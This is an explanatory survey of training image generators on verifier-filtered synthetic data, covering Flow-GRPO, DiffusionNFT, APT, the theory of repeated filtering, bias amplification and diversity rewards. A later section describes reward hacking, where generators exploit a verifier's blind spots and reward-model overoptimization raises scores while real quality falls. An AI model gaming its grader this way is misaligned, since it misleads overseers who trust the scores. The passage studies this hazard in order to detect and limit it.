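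The Flow-GRPO paper also compares its method with three simpler uses of the verdict. These drew groups of the same size, then fine-tuned on the best image, weighted images by reward, or trained on preference pairs. Flow-GRPO clearly outperformed all three on both GenEval and PickScore. Preference pairs came second when the generator regularly drew new images. Fine-tuning on the best image also improved over time, but reward weighting did not. On BAGEL, by contrast, weighting beat filtering. The Flow-GRPO comparison may favour Flow-GRPO somewhat, because the alternatives switched to an updated generator for sampling only every 40 steps.

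### DiffusionNFT: learning from failures with the denoising loss

Flow-GRPO has to store every step of every training image, and it depends on a particular random sampler. In *DiffusionNFT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) returned to the ordinary procedure of adding noise to a finished image and training the network to remove it. They call this the forward process, as opposed to the reverse process of generating an image. Their method needs only the finished images and their scores, so it works with any sampler.

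It first converts each reward into a number r between 0 and 1 by comparing the image with its group. An image at the group's mean gets 0.5. In the group of four above, the passing image gets 1 and each failure 0.21, if the method scales the differences by the group's spread. Write v_old for the velocity that the sampling copy of the generator predicts, v_θ for the prediction of the network in training, and δ for the difference v_θ − v_old. With v as the true velocity for the noisy image, the loss is

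$$L=r\,\big\|v_{\text{old}}+\beta\delta-v\big\|^2+(1-r)\,\big\|v_{\text{old}}-\beta\delta-v\big\|^2$$

where β now controls the size of the change. If r is 1, only the first term counts, and the network changes in a direction that fits the passing image better. If r is 0, only the second counts. It fits the opposite of the change to the failed image, so the change itself points away from that image. Simply subtracting the denoising loss of failed images would be risky, because the network could lower its total loss without limit by getting ever worse at them. Here both terms are squared errors, which can't fall below zero.

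Zheng and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the best solution is

$$v^{*}=v_{\text{old}}+\frac{2\alpha}{\beta}\,\big(v^{+}-v_{\text{old}}\big)$$

v⁺ is the velocity of a generator that has learned the passing images perfectly, and α is the probability that an image passes, given its noisy version. Filtering aims for v⁺ itself. Early in sampling, when the noise still hides the layout, α is about 0.2 for the dog and the car if r is simply 1 or 0. With β = 1, the solution goes 40% of the way to v⁺. With β = 0.1, it goes four times the whole distance and so overshoots the passing images, much as strong guidance exaggerates the effect of a prompt. Zheng and colleagues used both values.

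After each update, the sampling copy's weights move only part of the way towards those of the trained network. When the copy took on the new weights in full, the reward rose quickly at first but training became unstable. Training was slow when the copy kept 90% of its old weights at each update.

DiffusionNFT raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 0.24 to 0.98 in about 1,000 training steps, while Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. The starting score of 0.24 was measured without guidance, and the same generator scores 0.63 with guidance, so more than half of the gain restores what guidance already provided. However, the trained generator no longer needs guidance, which halves the computation per image. Across four tasks, DiffusionNFT trained 3 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO.

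Training on one reward can weaken other skills. When Zheng and colleagues tested the generators from *Flow-GRPO*, the one trained on PickScore scored 0.54 on GenEval, down from 0.63 before that training. They therefore trained a single generator on five rewards, starting with three learned models of image quality and prompt match, then adding GenEval and lettering. It reached 0.94 on GenEval and 0.91 on lettering. Its aesthetic score also rose from 5.36 to 6.01 and its ImageReward score from 0.85 to 1.49, though it was not trained on either. Because learned reward models tend to favour similar images, these two gains are weaker evidence of quality than human ratings would be.

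When Zheng and colleagues removed the loss on failing images, the reward collapsed almost at once. They conclude that diffusion models need negative examples. That seems too general, because DreamSync improved over three rounds while training only on passing images, and fine-tuning on the best image of each group also worked in Liu and colleagues' comparison. Zheng and colleagues sampled without guidance and fed new images back after every iteration, which may have let more errors accumulate.

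### Rewriting the prompts each round

All the methods described so far use a fixed list of prompts. As the generator improves, there are more prompts for which every image in the group passes, and those prompts stop being useful. In *APT* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), language models write new prompts each round, aimed at whatever the generator currently does badly.

The system starts by writing 2,609 test prompts, each with up to ten criteria, such as "Verify that exactly two puppies are present". In each round, the generator draws images for 120 of these prompts. The vision-language model GPT-4.1-mini checks each image against one criterion at a time and returns 1 if the image meets it and 0 if not. The language model GPT-5.4 then looks for recurring failures in the results and writes 480 new training prompts. Most of them target weak skills, and a smaller share covers skills that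 the generator has partly or fully mastered. The generator trains on these prompts for 20 steps with DiffusionNFT. The reward is the share of criteria that an image meets, again judged by GPT-4.1-mini. Most of the generators went through 20 rounds.

For comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained each generator with the same grader on an equally large set of prompts that human experts assembled. The table gives the average score over five benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 100, and a separate diversity score for the images.

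| Generator | Average: original | Average: experts' prompts | Average: APT | Diversity: original | Diversity: experts' prompts | Diversity: APT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lens | 57.06 | 68.61 | 71.26 | 0.257 | 0.184 | 0.174 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 48.34 | 55.94 | 57.92 | 0.254 | 0.173 | 0.164 |
| FLUX.1 dev | 47.11 | 52.32 | 57.81 | 0.244 | 0.208 | 0.203 |
| LongCat-Image | 55.92 | 64.05 | 67.72 | 0.309 | 0.220 | 0.215 |

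APT had the highest average for every generator. Except on FLUX.1 dev, however, using the experts' prompts also produced most of the gain, and the rewritten prompts added two to four points. Repeating the diagnosis contributed even less. Lens still averaged 70.34 when the system kept writing new prompts for it but never retested the updated generator. The choice of language model made a larger difference, with averages from 68.83 for Grok-4.6 to 72.27 for Qwen3.5-122B, an open model.

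Zhang and colleagues describe the system as a step towards recursive self-improvement. But the generator supplies only images, and the models that diagnose it, write its prompts and grade it do not improve from round to round.

Diversity fell by 17% to 35% with APT and almost as much with the experts' prompts, so the rewriting was not the main cause. Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss to reinforcement learning in general. Each criterion applies to a single image, so variety does not increase the reward.

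Broad training with APT also left Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium weak at positioning objects. Its accuracy on GenEval's position prompts rose only from 0.260 to 0.335, whereas Flow-GRPO had raised it to 0.99 using a detector and many prompts about positions. When Zhang and colleagues based the diagnosis on GenEval's own prompts, position accuracy reached 0.680. But accuracy on pairs of objects fell from 0.854 to 0.745, and the score on long prompts fell from 83.67 to 79.02, both below the original generator's scores.

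The diagnosis can find only the failures that GPT-4.1-mini detects. If this grader regularly counts six cups as five, the report lists counting as a strength, and the next round contains fewer prompts that could correct the mistake.

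## What repeated filtering converges to

One round of filtering with a perfect verifier raises the share of correct images but leaves their relative proportions unchanged. If the verifier instead returns graded scores, even small differences in score can change those proportions over many rounds. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out what such a loop converges to in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*.

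### Choosing one image out of K

Midjourney, a commercial image generator, shows users four images for each prompt, and they can request a larger version of the one they like best. The dataset JourneyDB contains images users picked this way, so a generator trained on it learns from filtered output. Ferbach and colleagues modeled this process mathematically, and their model applies equally well when a verifier picks the images.

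In round t, the generator has the distribution p_t and draws K images. (K is now a number of candidates, not the set of kept images.) Each image x has a score r(x), and the verifier picks image k with probability

$$P(\text{pick }k)=\frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{r(x_j)}}$$

A higher score makes an image more likely to win, but any of the K images can win. After many such choices, the generator trains on the winners alone. The model assumes that it learns their distribution perfectly, which gives

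$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\frac{1}{K}\left(e^{r(x)}+\sum_{j=2}^{K}e^{r(x_j)}\right)}\right]$$

The denominator is the average of e^r over the K images in the group. As K grows, this average approaches the mean over everything the generator draws, and the rule becomes

$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

Each round therefore multiplies the probability of an image x by e^{r(x)} and then rescales the probabilities so they add up to one. After t rounds, p_t(x) is proportional to p₀(x)e^{t r(x)}.

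Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty leads to the same kind of formula. It maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the original generator. Writing p_β for the distribution proportional to p₀(x)e^{r(x)/β}, and Z for the constant that makes it add up to one, we get

$$\mathbb{E}_p[r]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_0)=\beta\log Z-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_\beta)$$

Only the last term depends on p, and it is best when p equals p_β. Setting the exponents r/β and t r equal gives β = 1/t. With large groups, t rounds of filtering have the same result as reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength 1/t. Flow-GRPO keeps its penalty fixed and always measures it from the original generator. A filtering loop starts each round from the latest generator, so its effective penalty falls to 1/2 after two rounds and 1/20 after 20.

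Suppose that half of the correct images show a dog sitting and half show a dog lying down, and that the verifier scores the sitting dogs 0.1 higher even though both kinds are equally correct. The ratio of sitting to lying dogs then grows by a factor of e^{0.1}, or 1.105, in each round. After three rounds, the split is 57:43, which would be hard to notice. It reaches 88:12 after 20 rounds and 99:1 after 50.

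Smaller groups slow this down, because choosing among K images can raise the probability of any image at most K-fold. With four candidates, as on Midjourney, the split after 20 rounds is about 82:18. Best-of-N selection speeds it up because it always keeps the top-scoring image. If every sitting dog scored even slightly higher than every lying one, a lying dog would be kept from a group of eight only when all eight were lying, which happens in one of 256 groups. Lying dogs would then almost disappear after one round. Real scores also vary within each kind, which makes the change less abrupt.

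### Where the loop stops

With large groups, the rule for one round also shows how fast the scores rise:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[e^r]=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{2r}]}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^r]}=\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^r]+\frac{\operatorname{Var}_{p_t}[e^r]}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^r]}$$

Let r* be the highest score that the original generator's images can reach. The average in the last denominator cannot exceed e^{r*}, so the gain is at least the variance divided by e^{r*}. For groups of any size, Ferbach and colleagues prove that

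$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[e^r]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^r]+\frac{K-1}{K}\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}_{p_t}[e^r]}{e^{r_*}}$$

Each round raises the average score because the images' scores differ, and each round reduces those differences. Because the average has an upper limit, the gains and the variance in scores must both shrink to zero. The loop stops changing only when all the images have the same score.

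If the original generator has some chance of drawing an image with the top score, the limit is

$$p_*(x)=\frac{p_0(x)\,\mathbf{1}[r(x)=r_*]}{P_0(r=r_*)}$$

where the bold 1 is again one if the condition holds and zero otherwise. This is the original distribution restricted to the top-scoring images. Two images with the same score get the same factor in every round, so their ratio never changes. Sitting and lying dogs that both have the top score therefore stay in their original proportion forever.

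How much variety survives depends on how many images share the top score. A pass-or-fail check gives every correct image the top score. But an aesthetic model returns a number with many decimals, so images rarely tie, and the limit may contain little more than one picture per prompt.

In the limit, repeated filtering yields only images that the original generator could draw, just as a single round does. A real generator, however, may carry over some skills from other prompts.

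### When a pass-or-fail check stops narrowing the images

Suppose the detector always gives the same verdict for the same image, and the generator learns the kept images perfectly. In the first round, the filter keeps the 20 correct images out of 100. The updated generator draws only images that pass, so all 100 pass in the second round and training leaves the generator unchanged. In terms of the earlier formula, applying the filter to q gives q again.

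Ferbach and colleagues' choice rule leads to the same result more slowly. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, choosing from large groups raises the share of correct images from 20% to 40% in one round and to 97% in five. The relative proportions of the correct images don't change.

If the variety among correct images keeps falling from round to round, something else must be reducing it. Graded scores are one cause. DreamSync, for example, kept the qualifying image with the highest aesthetic score, so it favoured some correct images over others in every round.

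Imperfect learning has a similar effect even when the verdict is only a pass or a fail. The generator learns only roughly what the passing images have in common, so its next batch again includes some that fail. Suppose the detector passes 95% of correct pictures of a sitting dog but only 86% of those of a lying dog, perhaps because it sometimes misses a dog that is close to the ground. If these pass rates stay the same in each new batch, the ratio of sitting to lying dogs grows by a factor of 0.95/0.86, or about 1.105, per round. A score gap of 0.1 gives the same factor, so the split is again 88:12 after 20 rounds. Verdicts that vary at random, such as those of a vision-language model that samples its answers, have this effect even if the generator learns perfectly.

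When the training set is small, rare kinds of images can also be missing from it by chance, even without a filter.

### Experiments on CIFAR-10

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplanes, cats and ships. They first trained a flow model on the 50,000 training photographs. The model takes no prompt and generates all ten classes in roughly equal numbers. In each round, it generated 50,000 images, and they used the choice rule to keep 2,500. They do not state K for this experiment, but keeping one image in 20 suggests groups of 20. The scores came from VGG11, an image classifier with 92.39% accuracy on the test photographs.

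In one experiment, the score was five times the probability that the classifier gave to "aeroplane", and the generator's output collapsed to aeroplanes within ten rounds. This preference is very strong. Scores range from 0 to 5, so one round with the full gap is equivalent to 50 rounds with a gap of 0.1. With groups of 20 and a classifier that is always certain, the choice rule would raise the share of aeroplanes from 10% to about 82% in the first round. The result confirms the theorem, but for a score that directly rewarded aeroplanes.

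In another experiment, closer to how developers use verifiers, the score was proportional to the classifier's confidence in its top class, whichever class that was. The shares of the ten classes still became more unequal over successive rounds, because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others and the filter favoured those classes. Three independent runs gave similar curves.

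Meanwhile, precision, the share of generated images that resemble real ones, rose. FID, which measures the distance between generated and real images as whole collections, got much worse. Ferbach and colleagues attribute most of this to the unequal class shares, not to poorer images. A developer who looked only at individual images would therefore have seen an improvement.

A detector's confidence is a similar kind of score. Ranking the passing images by confidence favours large, complete objects in every round, as a stricter threshold would.

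### How filtering amplifies bias

Any group of images that scores slightly lower on average shrinks in the same way as the less favoured CIFAR-10 classes. In images of people, this group may be those of a certain age or skin colour whom the verifier recognises less reliably. The scores may also reflect the tastes of a few people. The LAION-Aesthetics datasets contain images selected by a model trained on ratings from the Simulacra Aesthetic Captions dataset. Ferbach and colleagues point out that, according to the Simulacra documentation, the raters were mostly from Western, educated and rich societies.

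Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, followed such effects over many generations of models trained on the outputs of earlier ones. They found that the process can reduce accuracy, fairness and the representation of minority groups, even when the first dataset is unbiased. A model's mistakes enter the next model's training data, where nothing marks them as mistakes.

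*Data Feedback Loops*, an earlier study of models that train on records of their own predictions, found that amplification depends closely on whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data. If 60% of the cooks in the training pictures are women and the generator draws women 60% of the time, the next generator trains on the same proportion. If it always draws the more common type, the proportion jumps to 100%. Filtering by a graded score and strong guidance both push a generator that matches its training data toward over-representing the more common type.

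The usual quality measures may not reveal a growing imbalance in a model's outputs. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) trained language models repeatedly on synthetic biographies. Differences between demographic groups grew while perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts text, was still improving. The effect was strongest when the models trained on their own output. The experiment used no images and no detector, but the result resembles the one on CIFAR-10, where precision rose as the class shares drifted apart.

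### Mixing in real images

One remedy is to add real images to the training set in every round. Let λ now be the number of filtered images per real image, and p_ref the distribution of the real ones. The new generator then has the distribution

$$p_{t+1}(x)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)+\lambda\,H(x)\,p_t(x)}{1+\lambda}$$

where H(x) is the factor by which the choice among K images changes the probability of x. If the loop starts from p_ref, the expected value of e^r stays above its starting value in every later round. Ferbach and colleagues also prove that the generator stays close to the real images:

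$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})\le-\log\big(1-\lambda(K-1)\big)\qquad\text{if }\lambda<\frac{1}{K-1}$$

The proof uses the fact that H is never larger than K. Suppose that in round t no image is more than C times as likely as it was at the start. After the next round, no image is more than (1 + λKC)/(1 + λ) times as likely as it was at the start. If C = 1/(1 − λ(K−1)), this equals C, so the limit holds in every round. The divergence is therefore at most log C.

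This strict condition holds exactly when the filtered images make up less than 1/K of the training set. With four candidates per choice, more than 75% of the training images must be real, and with 20 candidates, more than 95%.

In the CIFAR-10 test with real images, λ was 1/2, so filtered samples made up a third of the training set. This satisfies the condition only if K is 2. With groups of 20, λ would have to be below 0.053, so the theorem probably doesn't cover the experiment. It also narrowly fails to cover two smaller tests on artificial data, which used pairs (K = 2) and equal numbers of real and filtered samples (λ = 1), because the expression inside the logarithm is then zero and the bound is infinite.

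Nevertheless, mixing kept the ten classes at roughly equal shares, and the average score rose for some rounds and then levelled off. The formula for the mixture suggests a simpler reason. Whatever the filter does, a fraction 1/(1+λ) of the training set has the original mix of classes. With λ = 1/2, a class that starts at 10% makes up between 6.7% and 40% of every training set. If the generator learns each training set well, no class can disappear, however large K is.

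The theorem also applies if the reference images come from the original generator, which helps when no suitable photographs exist. But unfiltered images from that generator bring its mistakes back. In the dog-and-car example, adding two such images for each filtered one would hold the share of correct images at about 47%, because two thirds of the training set would be only 20% correct. A developer can avoid this by reusing the images that passed in the first round, which are correct if the verifier is correct and still have the original variety.

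### Alternating between conflicting scores

Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, dispute the idea that only real data can prevent the collapse. They keep the choice rule but use two scores. For each choice, the score is r₁ with probability q and r₂ otherwise. With large groups, one round becomes

$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\left(q\,\frac{e^{r_1(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r_1}]}+(1-q)\,\frac{e^{r_2(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r_2}]}\right)$$

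Suppose r₁ gives sitting dogs 5 points more than lying ones and r₂ does the reverse. If sitting dogs have become rare, the average of e^{r₁} is low, so each sitting dog gets a large boost whenever r₁ is used to select. With q = 1/2, sitting dogs that have fallen to 1% of the images return to 30% in a single round. With groups of 20, their share would rise only to about 8%, because only 18% of the groups contain a sitting dog.

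Adding the two scores would not have this effect. The sum is a single score, so the loop would again drive the generator towards the images with the highest total.

Falahati and colleagues prove that the loop keeps both kinds of image, with shares close to q and 1 − q, if two conditions hold. The two scores must favour clearly different images, and images that neither score favours must make up a smaller share after every round. In the ideal case, the shares are exactly q and 1 − q, which is also the weighted Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for a compromise between parties with unequal influence.

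The guarantee fails when the differences in score are small. If each score favours its own kind by a gap Δ, then under the update formula the kind with the smaller weight survives only if e^Δ is larger than the ratio of the larger weight to the smaller. With a gap of 0.1, even a 55:45 split in weight eventually eliminates that kind. When Falahati and colleagues tested the method on points in a plane, the model kept both preferred spots only if they were more than about 2 units apart. When they were closer, it settled on a compromise between them.

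For CIFAR-10, Falahati and colleagues used the same setup as Ferbach and colleagues, and each preference favoured one class. The table gives the entropy of the class shares, which is 0 if all the images belong to one class and 2.30 if the ten classes are equally common. The third column gives what the entropy would be if the class shares exactly matched the preference weights.

| Preferences and weights | Measured entropy | Entropy if shares match weights | FID (lower is better) |
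|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.032 | 0 | 100.0 |
| Two, 10:90 | 0.010 | 0.325 | 90.1 |
| Two, 20:80 | 0.113 | 0.500 | 85.3 |
| Two, 30:70 | 0.036 | 0.611 | 83.2 |
| Two, 40:60 | 0.791 | 0.673 | 80.2 |
| Two, 50:50 | 1.098 | 0.693 | 77.6 |
| Three, equal | 1.357 | 1.099 | 64.2 |
| Four, equal | 1.670 | 1.386 | 44.5 |
| Five, equal | 1.687 | 1.609 | 35.9 |

With balanced weights, the method prevented the collapse, and some images from other classes also remained. With weights of 30:70 or more uneven, almost all the images belonged to one class, although the theory predicts a stable mixture when the preferences clearly differ. Small groups of candidates would explain this, since the proof assumes a very large number per choice. Choosing among K images multiplies the share of a rare kind by at most K, so a preference that decides only a fraction q of the choices can keep its preferred kind from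 disappearing only if qK is above about 1. At q = 0.1, that requires more than about ten candidates per choice.

More preferences also gave a better FID, but partly because each new preference favored another class. The method preserves the variety that someone has described in a score. For the dog and the car, a developer could alternate between two aesthetic models that favor different images. Both should select only from images that passed the detector's check, because otherwise incorrect images that one of them scores highly would enter the training set.

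### Rewarding variety within a group

In reinforcement learning, the generator already draws a group of images for each prompt, so the reward can take the whole group into account. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, start from a list of D kinds of image that should all appear, such as different colours. Each image x has a score r_d(x) between 0 and 1 for each kind d. The reward for a set of k images is

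$$G=\sum_{d=1}^{D}\max_{i\le k}\,r_d(x_i)$$

An image earns credit for a kind only by as much as it beats every other image in the set. If a pair shows two equally clear sitting dogs, neither earns anything for "sitting". If one dog sits and the other lies, both earn credit. When every image belongs to exactly one kind and kind d has the share s_d, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[G]=\sum_{d=1}^{D}\left[1-(1-s_d)^k\right]$$

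This is the expected number of kinds in the set. For pairs of dogs, it is 1.21 when the split is 88:12 and 1.5, the highest possible value, when the split is 50:50. Onoda and colleagues prove that equal shares are the only best solution whenever k is at least 2. With k = 1, the sum is 1 for every split, so a reward for single images cannot favour this kind of variety.

Their colour test used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and a fixed rule that measured seven colour categories from the pixels. For each test prompt, they drew 12 images, took the best score for each colour and averaged the results. The average was 0.236 for the original generator, 0.227 after training with the same scores for single images, and 0.370 with the new method.

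They then applied the method to pictures of people at work. Their balance score is 1 if five categories of perceived race are equally common and 0 if only one appears. On 200 test prompts that named occupations, the score rose from 0.494 to 0.771, as measured by a face classifier not used in training. A simpler method that rewards images of rarer categories reached 0.561. Automatic scores for image quality and fit to the prompt did not fall. On the generator FLUX.1-dev, the gain was smaller, from 0.387 to 0.581.

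The balance score pools images from all prompts, and variety within a single prompt improved much less. For 19% of prompts, a set of 16 images included all five categories, up from 9% before training. A generator that drew the categories equally often for every prompt would achieve this for 86%. The method can favour only categories that someone has listed and that the generator already draws at least occasionally.

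*Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes DRIFT, a method that needs no list. It builds on the same kind of training as Flow-GRPO, which came from a different group. DRIFT gives each image a bonus for being unlike the others in its group and adds random noise to the encoded prompt during training. It also generates twice as many images as it needs and trains on a subset with similar scores, leaving out the extremes.

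Their theoretical argument starts from the formula for p_β. As the penalty β approaches zero, the best distribution shrinks to a Dirac delta, which puts all the probability on the highest-scoring image, assuming only one image has the top score. With a pass-or-fail detector, the limit would cover all the images that pass. They also explain why the KL penalty gives limited protection in practice. Training computes the penalty only on images that the current generator draws, so once dogs lying down have disappeared from the samples, nothing pushes the generator to bring them back.

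They measured the loss on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with PickScore as the reward. The four middle columns of the table measure diversity, and higher values mean more variety.

| Training | DreamSim | CLIP | Recall | Vendi score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.647 | 0.213 | 1.000 | 72.7 | 0.173 |
| GRPO | 0.376 | 0.097 | 0.069 | 36.2 | 0.735 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.401 | 0.109 | 0.083 | 39.1 | 0.741 |
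| DRIFT | 0.469 | 0.124 | 0.172 | 44.0 | 0.913 |

The KL penalty recovered little of the lost variety, although the Flow-GRPO paper concluded from sample images that the penalty prevented this loss. The two studies may have used penalties of different strengths, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

DRIFT preserved more variety than ordinary GRPO and reached a higher reward. As measured by DreamSim, it recovered about a third of the variety GRPO had lost, but DRIFT's bonus is itself based on DreamSim. On the three measures not used in training, it recovered between 11% and 23%.

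The bonus may only slow the narrowing. Liu and colleagues present a proof that it leaves the best possible policy unchanged, and without a KL penalty that policy still generates only the top-scoring image. They write that they aim to reduce the collapse during training and do not guarantee to eliminate it completely.

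## What happens when the verifier is wrong

Repeated filtering can narrow the range of images even if every image it keeps is correct. If the verifier passes wrong images, the loop may select for them, in which case further rounds make the generator worse. Whether this happens depends more on what kind of mistakes the verifier makes than on how often it makes them.

### Random errors and blind spots

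A vision-language model that samples its answers may pass an image once and fail it the next time. Suppose it passes a correct image 90% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time, independently on each check. If a developer checks every image five times and takes the majority verdict, 99.1% of the correct images pass and only 0.9% of the wrong ones. When 20% of the images are correct, this raises the share of kept images that are correct from 69% to 97%. Extra rounds of training also raise this share. With one check per image, each round multiplies the ratio of correct to wrong images by nine, so the share reaches 95% after the second round and 99.5% after the third.

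Other errors are systematic blind spots, where the detector misjudges the same kind of image in the same way every time. For example, it may confidently label a headless brown shape next to a car as a dog, and repeating the check five times will give the same answer.

Suppose that 20 of 100 images are correct and pass 90% of the time, one exploits a blind spot and always passes, and the other 79 never pass. In the first round, the exploiting image is one of about 19 that pass. But every round keeps all of the exploiting images and only 90% of the correct ones, so after n rounds

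$$\frac{\text{exploiting}}{\text{correct}}=\frac{0.01}{0.20}\left(\frac{1}{0.9}\right)^{n}$$

| Rounds | Correct images among those kept | Exploiting images among those kept | Pass rate in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% | 90.5% |
| 10 | 87% | 13% | 91.3% |
| 20 | 71% | 29% | 92.9% |
| 30 | 46% | 54% | 95.4% |

A developer who watched only the pass rate would see steady progress, while the share of correct images fell by half.

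The calculation assumes that each kind of image passes at the same rate in every round. This is realistic if correct images fail at random, or if the generator learns the kept images only roughly and still draws some that fail. If instead the same correct images always failed and the generator learned the kept images perfectly, every image from the second round on would pass, and the exploiting images would stay at 5%. Training may also make the dogs larger and clearer, which would raise the pass rate of correct images and slow the growth in the share of exploiting images.

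A general formula shows why the first round helps and the later ones do harm. Let v(x) be the probability that image x passes and g(x) any property of the image, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. If the generator learns the kept images perfectly, one round changes the average of g by

$$\mathbb{E}_{n+1}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{n}[g]=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_n(g,v)}{\mathbb{E}_n[v]}$$

The covariance is positive if images with a high g pass more often than others. In the first round, correct images pass far more often than the average image, and their share rises from 20% to 95%. After that, the only wrong images left are those that exploit the verifier, and they pass more often than the correct ones, so the covariance becomes negative even though the verifier has not changed.

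This pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who described it in the 1970s for monetary policy. In its usual wording, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. When they optimised a language model against one of the small models, the small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

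### How good a verifier has to be

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out when selected synthetic data is good enough to train on. In their theory, a model assigns labels to examples from two classes, a verifier discards some of them, and a new classifier trains on the rest. If t and f are again the pass rates for correct and wrong examples, the verifier can cope with a share of wrong labels up to

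$$p_\star=\frac{1}{1+f/t}$$

With unlimited data, the new classifier gets everything right if the share of wrong labels before filtering is below p⋆, and everything wrong if the share is above p⋆. The share is below p⋆ when correct labels outnumber wrong ones among those that pass, meaning the purity exceeds 50%. A verifier that passes 90% of correct labels and 10% of wrong ones has a p⋆ of 0.9. That is high enough for the dog-and-car prompt, where 80% of the images are wrong, but not for the harder prompt, where 98% are.

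A small majority of correct labels can be enough for a classifier to get an input right, because it gives only one answer for each input. An image generator learns the whole mixture, so if 31% of its training images are wrong, about 31% of the images it draws will still be wrong. However, one round raises the share of correct images under a weaker condition, which is that t is larger than f.

The theory covers a single round and treats all wrong examples alike, which hides blind spots. In the example above, only one of the 80 wrong images passes, so f is 1.25% and p⋆ is 0.99. By this measure the verifier is almost perfect, but that holds only for the first round. From the second round on, every remaining wrong image falls in the blind spot and passes, so f is 100%.

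In their first experiment, Feng and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to compute the eigenvalues of small matrices. It got 20.2% of its answers right to within 1%. When it produced 50 candidate answers for each matrix, at least one was right 60.4% of the time, but the model often failed to pick out a right one, and the candidate it rated most probable was right only 19.2% of the time.

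Feng and colleagues then trained new models on the first model's answers, using verifiers that kept every correct answer and a fixed share of the wrong ones. A model trained on ten million unchecked answers was worse than the model that had produced them. Using a perfect verifier nearly doubled the accuracy. The new model overtook the old one at a p⋆ of about 0.65, where the verifier still kept 54% of the wrong answers. They describe this p⋆ as close to the first model's error rate, as the theory predicts, but that model's accuracy was 20.2%, so its error rate was about 80%. The verifier could apparently be worse than the theory requires.

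Feng and colleagues' second experiment shows that a better model is not always a better verifier. Llama-2 wrote summaries of news articles, and either a fine-tuned Llama-3 or Llama-2 itself selected the summaries to train on. Llama-3 wrote better summaries, yet its selection was no better than a random one. Llama-2's own selection produced a model that beat the original. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 picked examples that were easy to learn from, and point out that the additional articles also brought new information. The measured p⋆ correctly ranked the two selectors before any training. The developer of an image generator can also compare verifiers before training by estimating t and f on a labelled sample of the generator's outputs, though the estimate holds only until the generator changes.

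The amount of data matters too. In simulations with a weak verifier, about 10,000 selected examples gave better results than a larger number.

### Where retraining ends if the verifier is biased

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, followed the loop over many rounds in linear regression, where a model predicts a number y from inputs x with a set of weights θ. The true weights are θ*, and the verifier compares each generated example with its own, possibly wrong, weights θ_c. An example passes if

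$$|y-x^{\top}\theta_c|\le r\|x\|+\sigma_c$$

A smaller r makes the check stricter, and σ_c allows for random noise in y. The verifier's bias is the distance between θ_c and θ*.

Even a biased verifier can help in the first rounds. A model trained on a few real examples has a large random error in its weights. The verifier discards generated examples far from its own predictions, which reduces this random error but adds some bias. The model improves as long as the reduction is larger than the added bias and there are enough generated examples.

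In the long run, the bias decides the result. Let D_k be the average squared distance between θ_c and the model's weights after k rounds. Yi and colleagues prove that D_k never exceeds a bound B_k, which starts at D_0 and follows the rule

$$B_{k+1}=\rho^2 B_k+\frac{\rho\,p\,\sigma^2}{n_k}$$

Here ρ is a constant between 0 and 1, p is the number of weights, σ is the size of the noise, and n_k is the number of kept examples per weight. The first term shrinks the bound by the same factor in every round, and the second approaches zero if the number of examples keeps growing. The weights therefore end up at θ_c, whatever the true weights are, and a stricter check only gets them there faster. Without a verifier, a round leaves the weights unchanged on average and only adds noise, which matches the earlier argument that unselected samples contain no new information.

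A made-up example with a single weight shows how early gains can reverse. The true value is 10, the verifier's value is 11, the first estimate is 6, and each round closes a fifth of the remaining gap to 11. After seven rounds the estimate is 9.95. Later rounds move it past 10 towards 11, so the error grows again, and the verifier's verdicts don't show when this starts. If the first estimate had been 15, the error would have shrunk from 5 towards 1 without growing again.

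Yi and colleagues also tested the loop on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained a small generator on 500 real images, then on its own filtered output for 40 rounds. The verifier was a network trained to tell real digits from generated ones, and for each digit the loop kept the 10% of images that the verifier rated most realistic. With the strongest verifier, FID (lower is better) fell to 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. That verifier had been trained on the same 60,000 images, so much of the generator's improvement came indirectly from real data. With weaker verifiers, the images stopped improving early or got worse, and with no verifier they got much worse.

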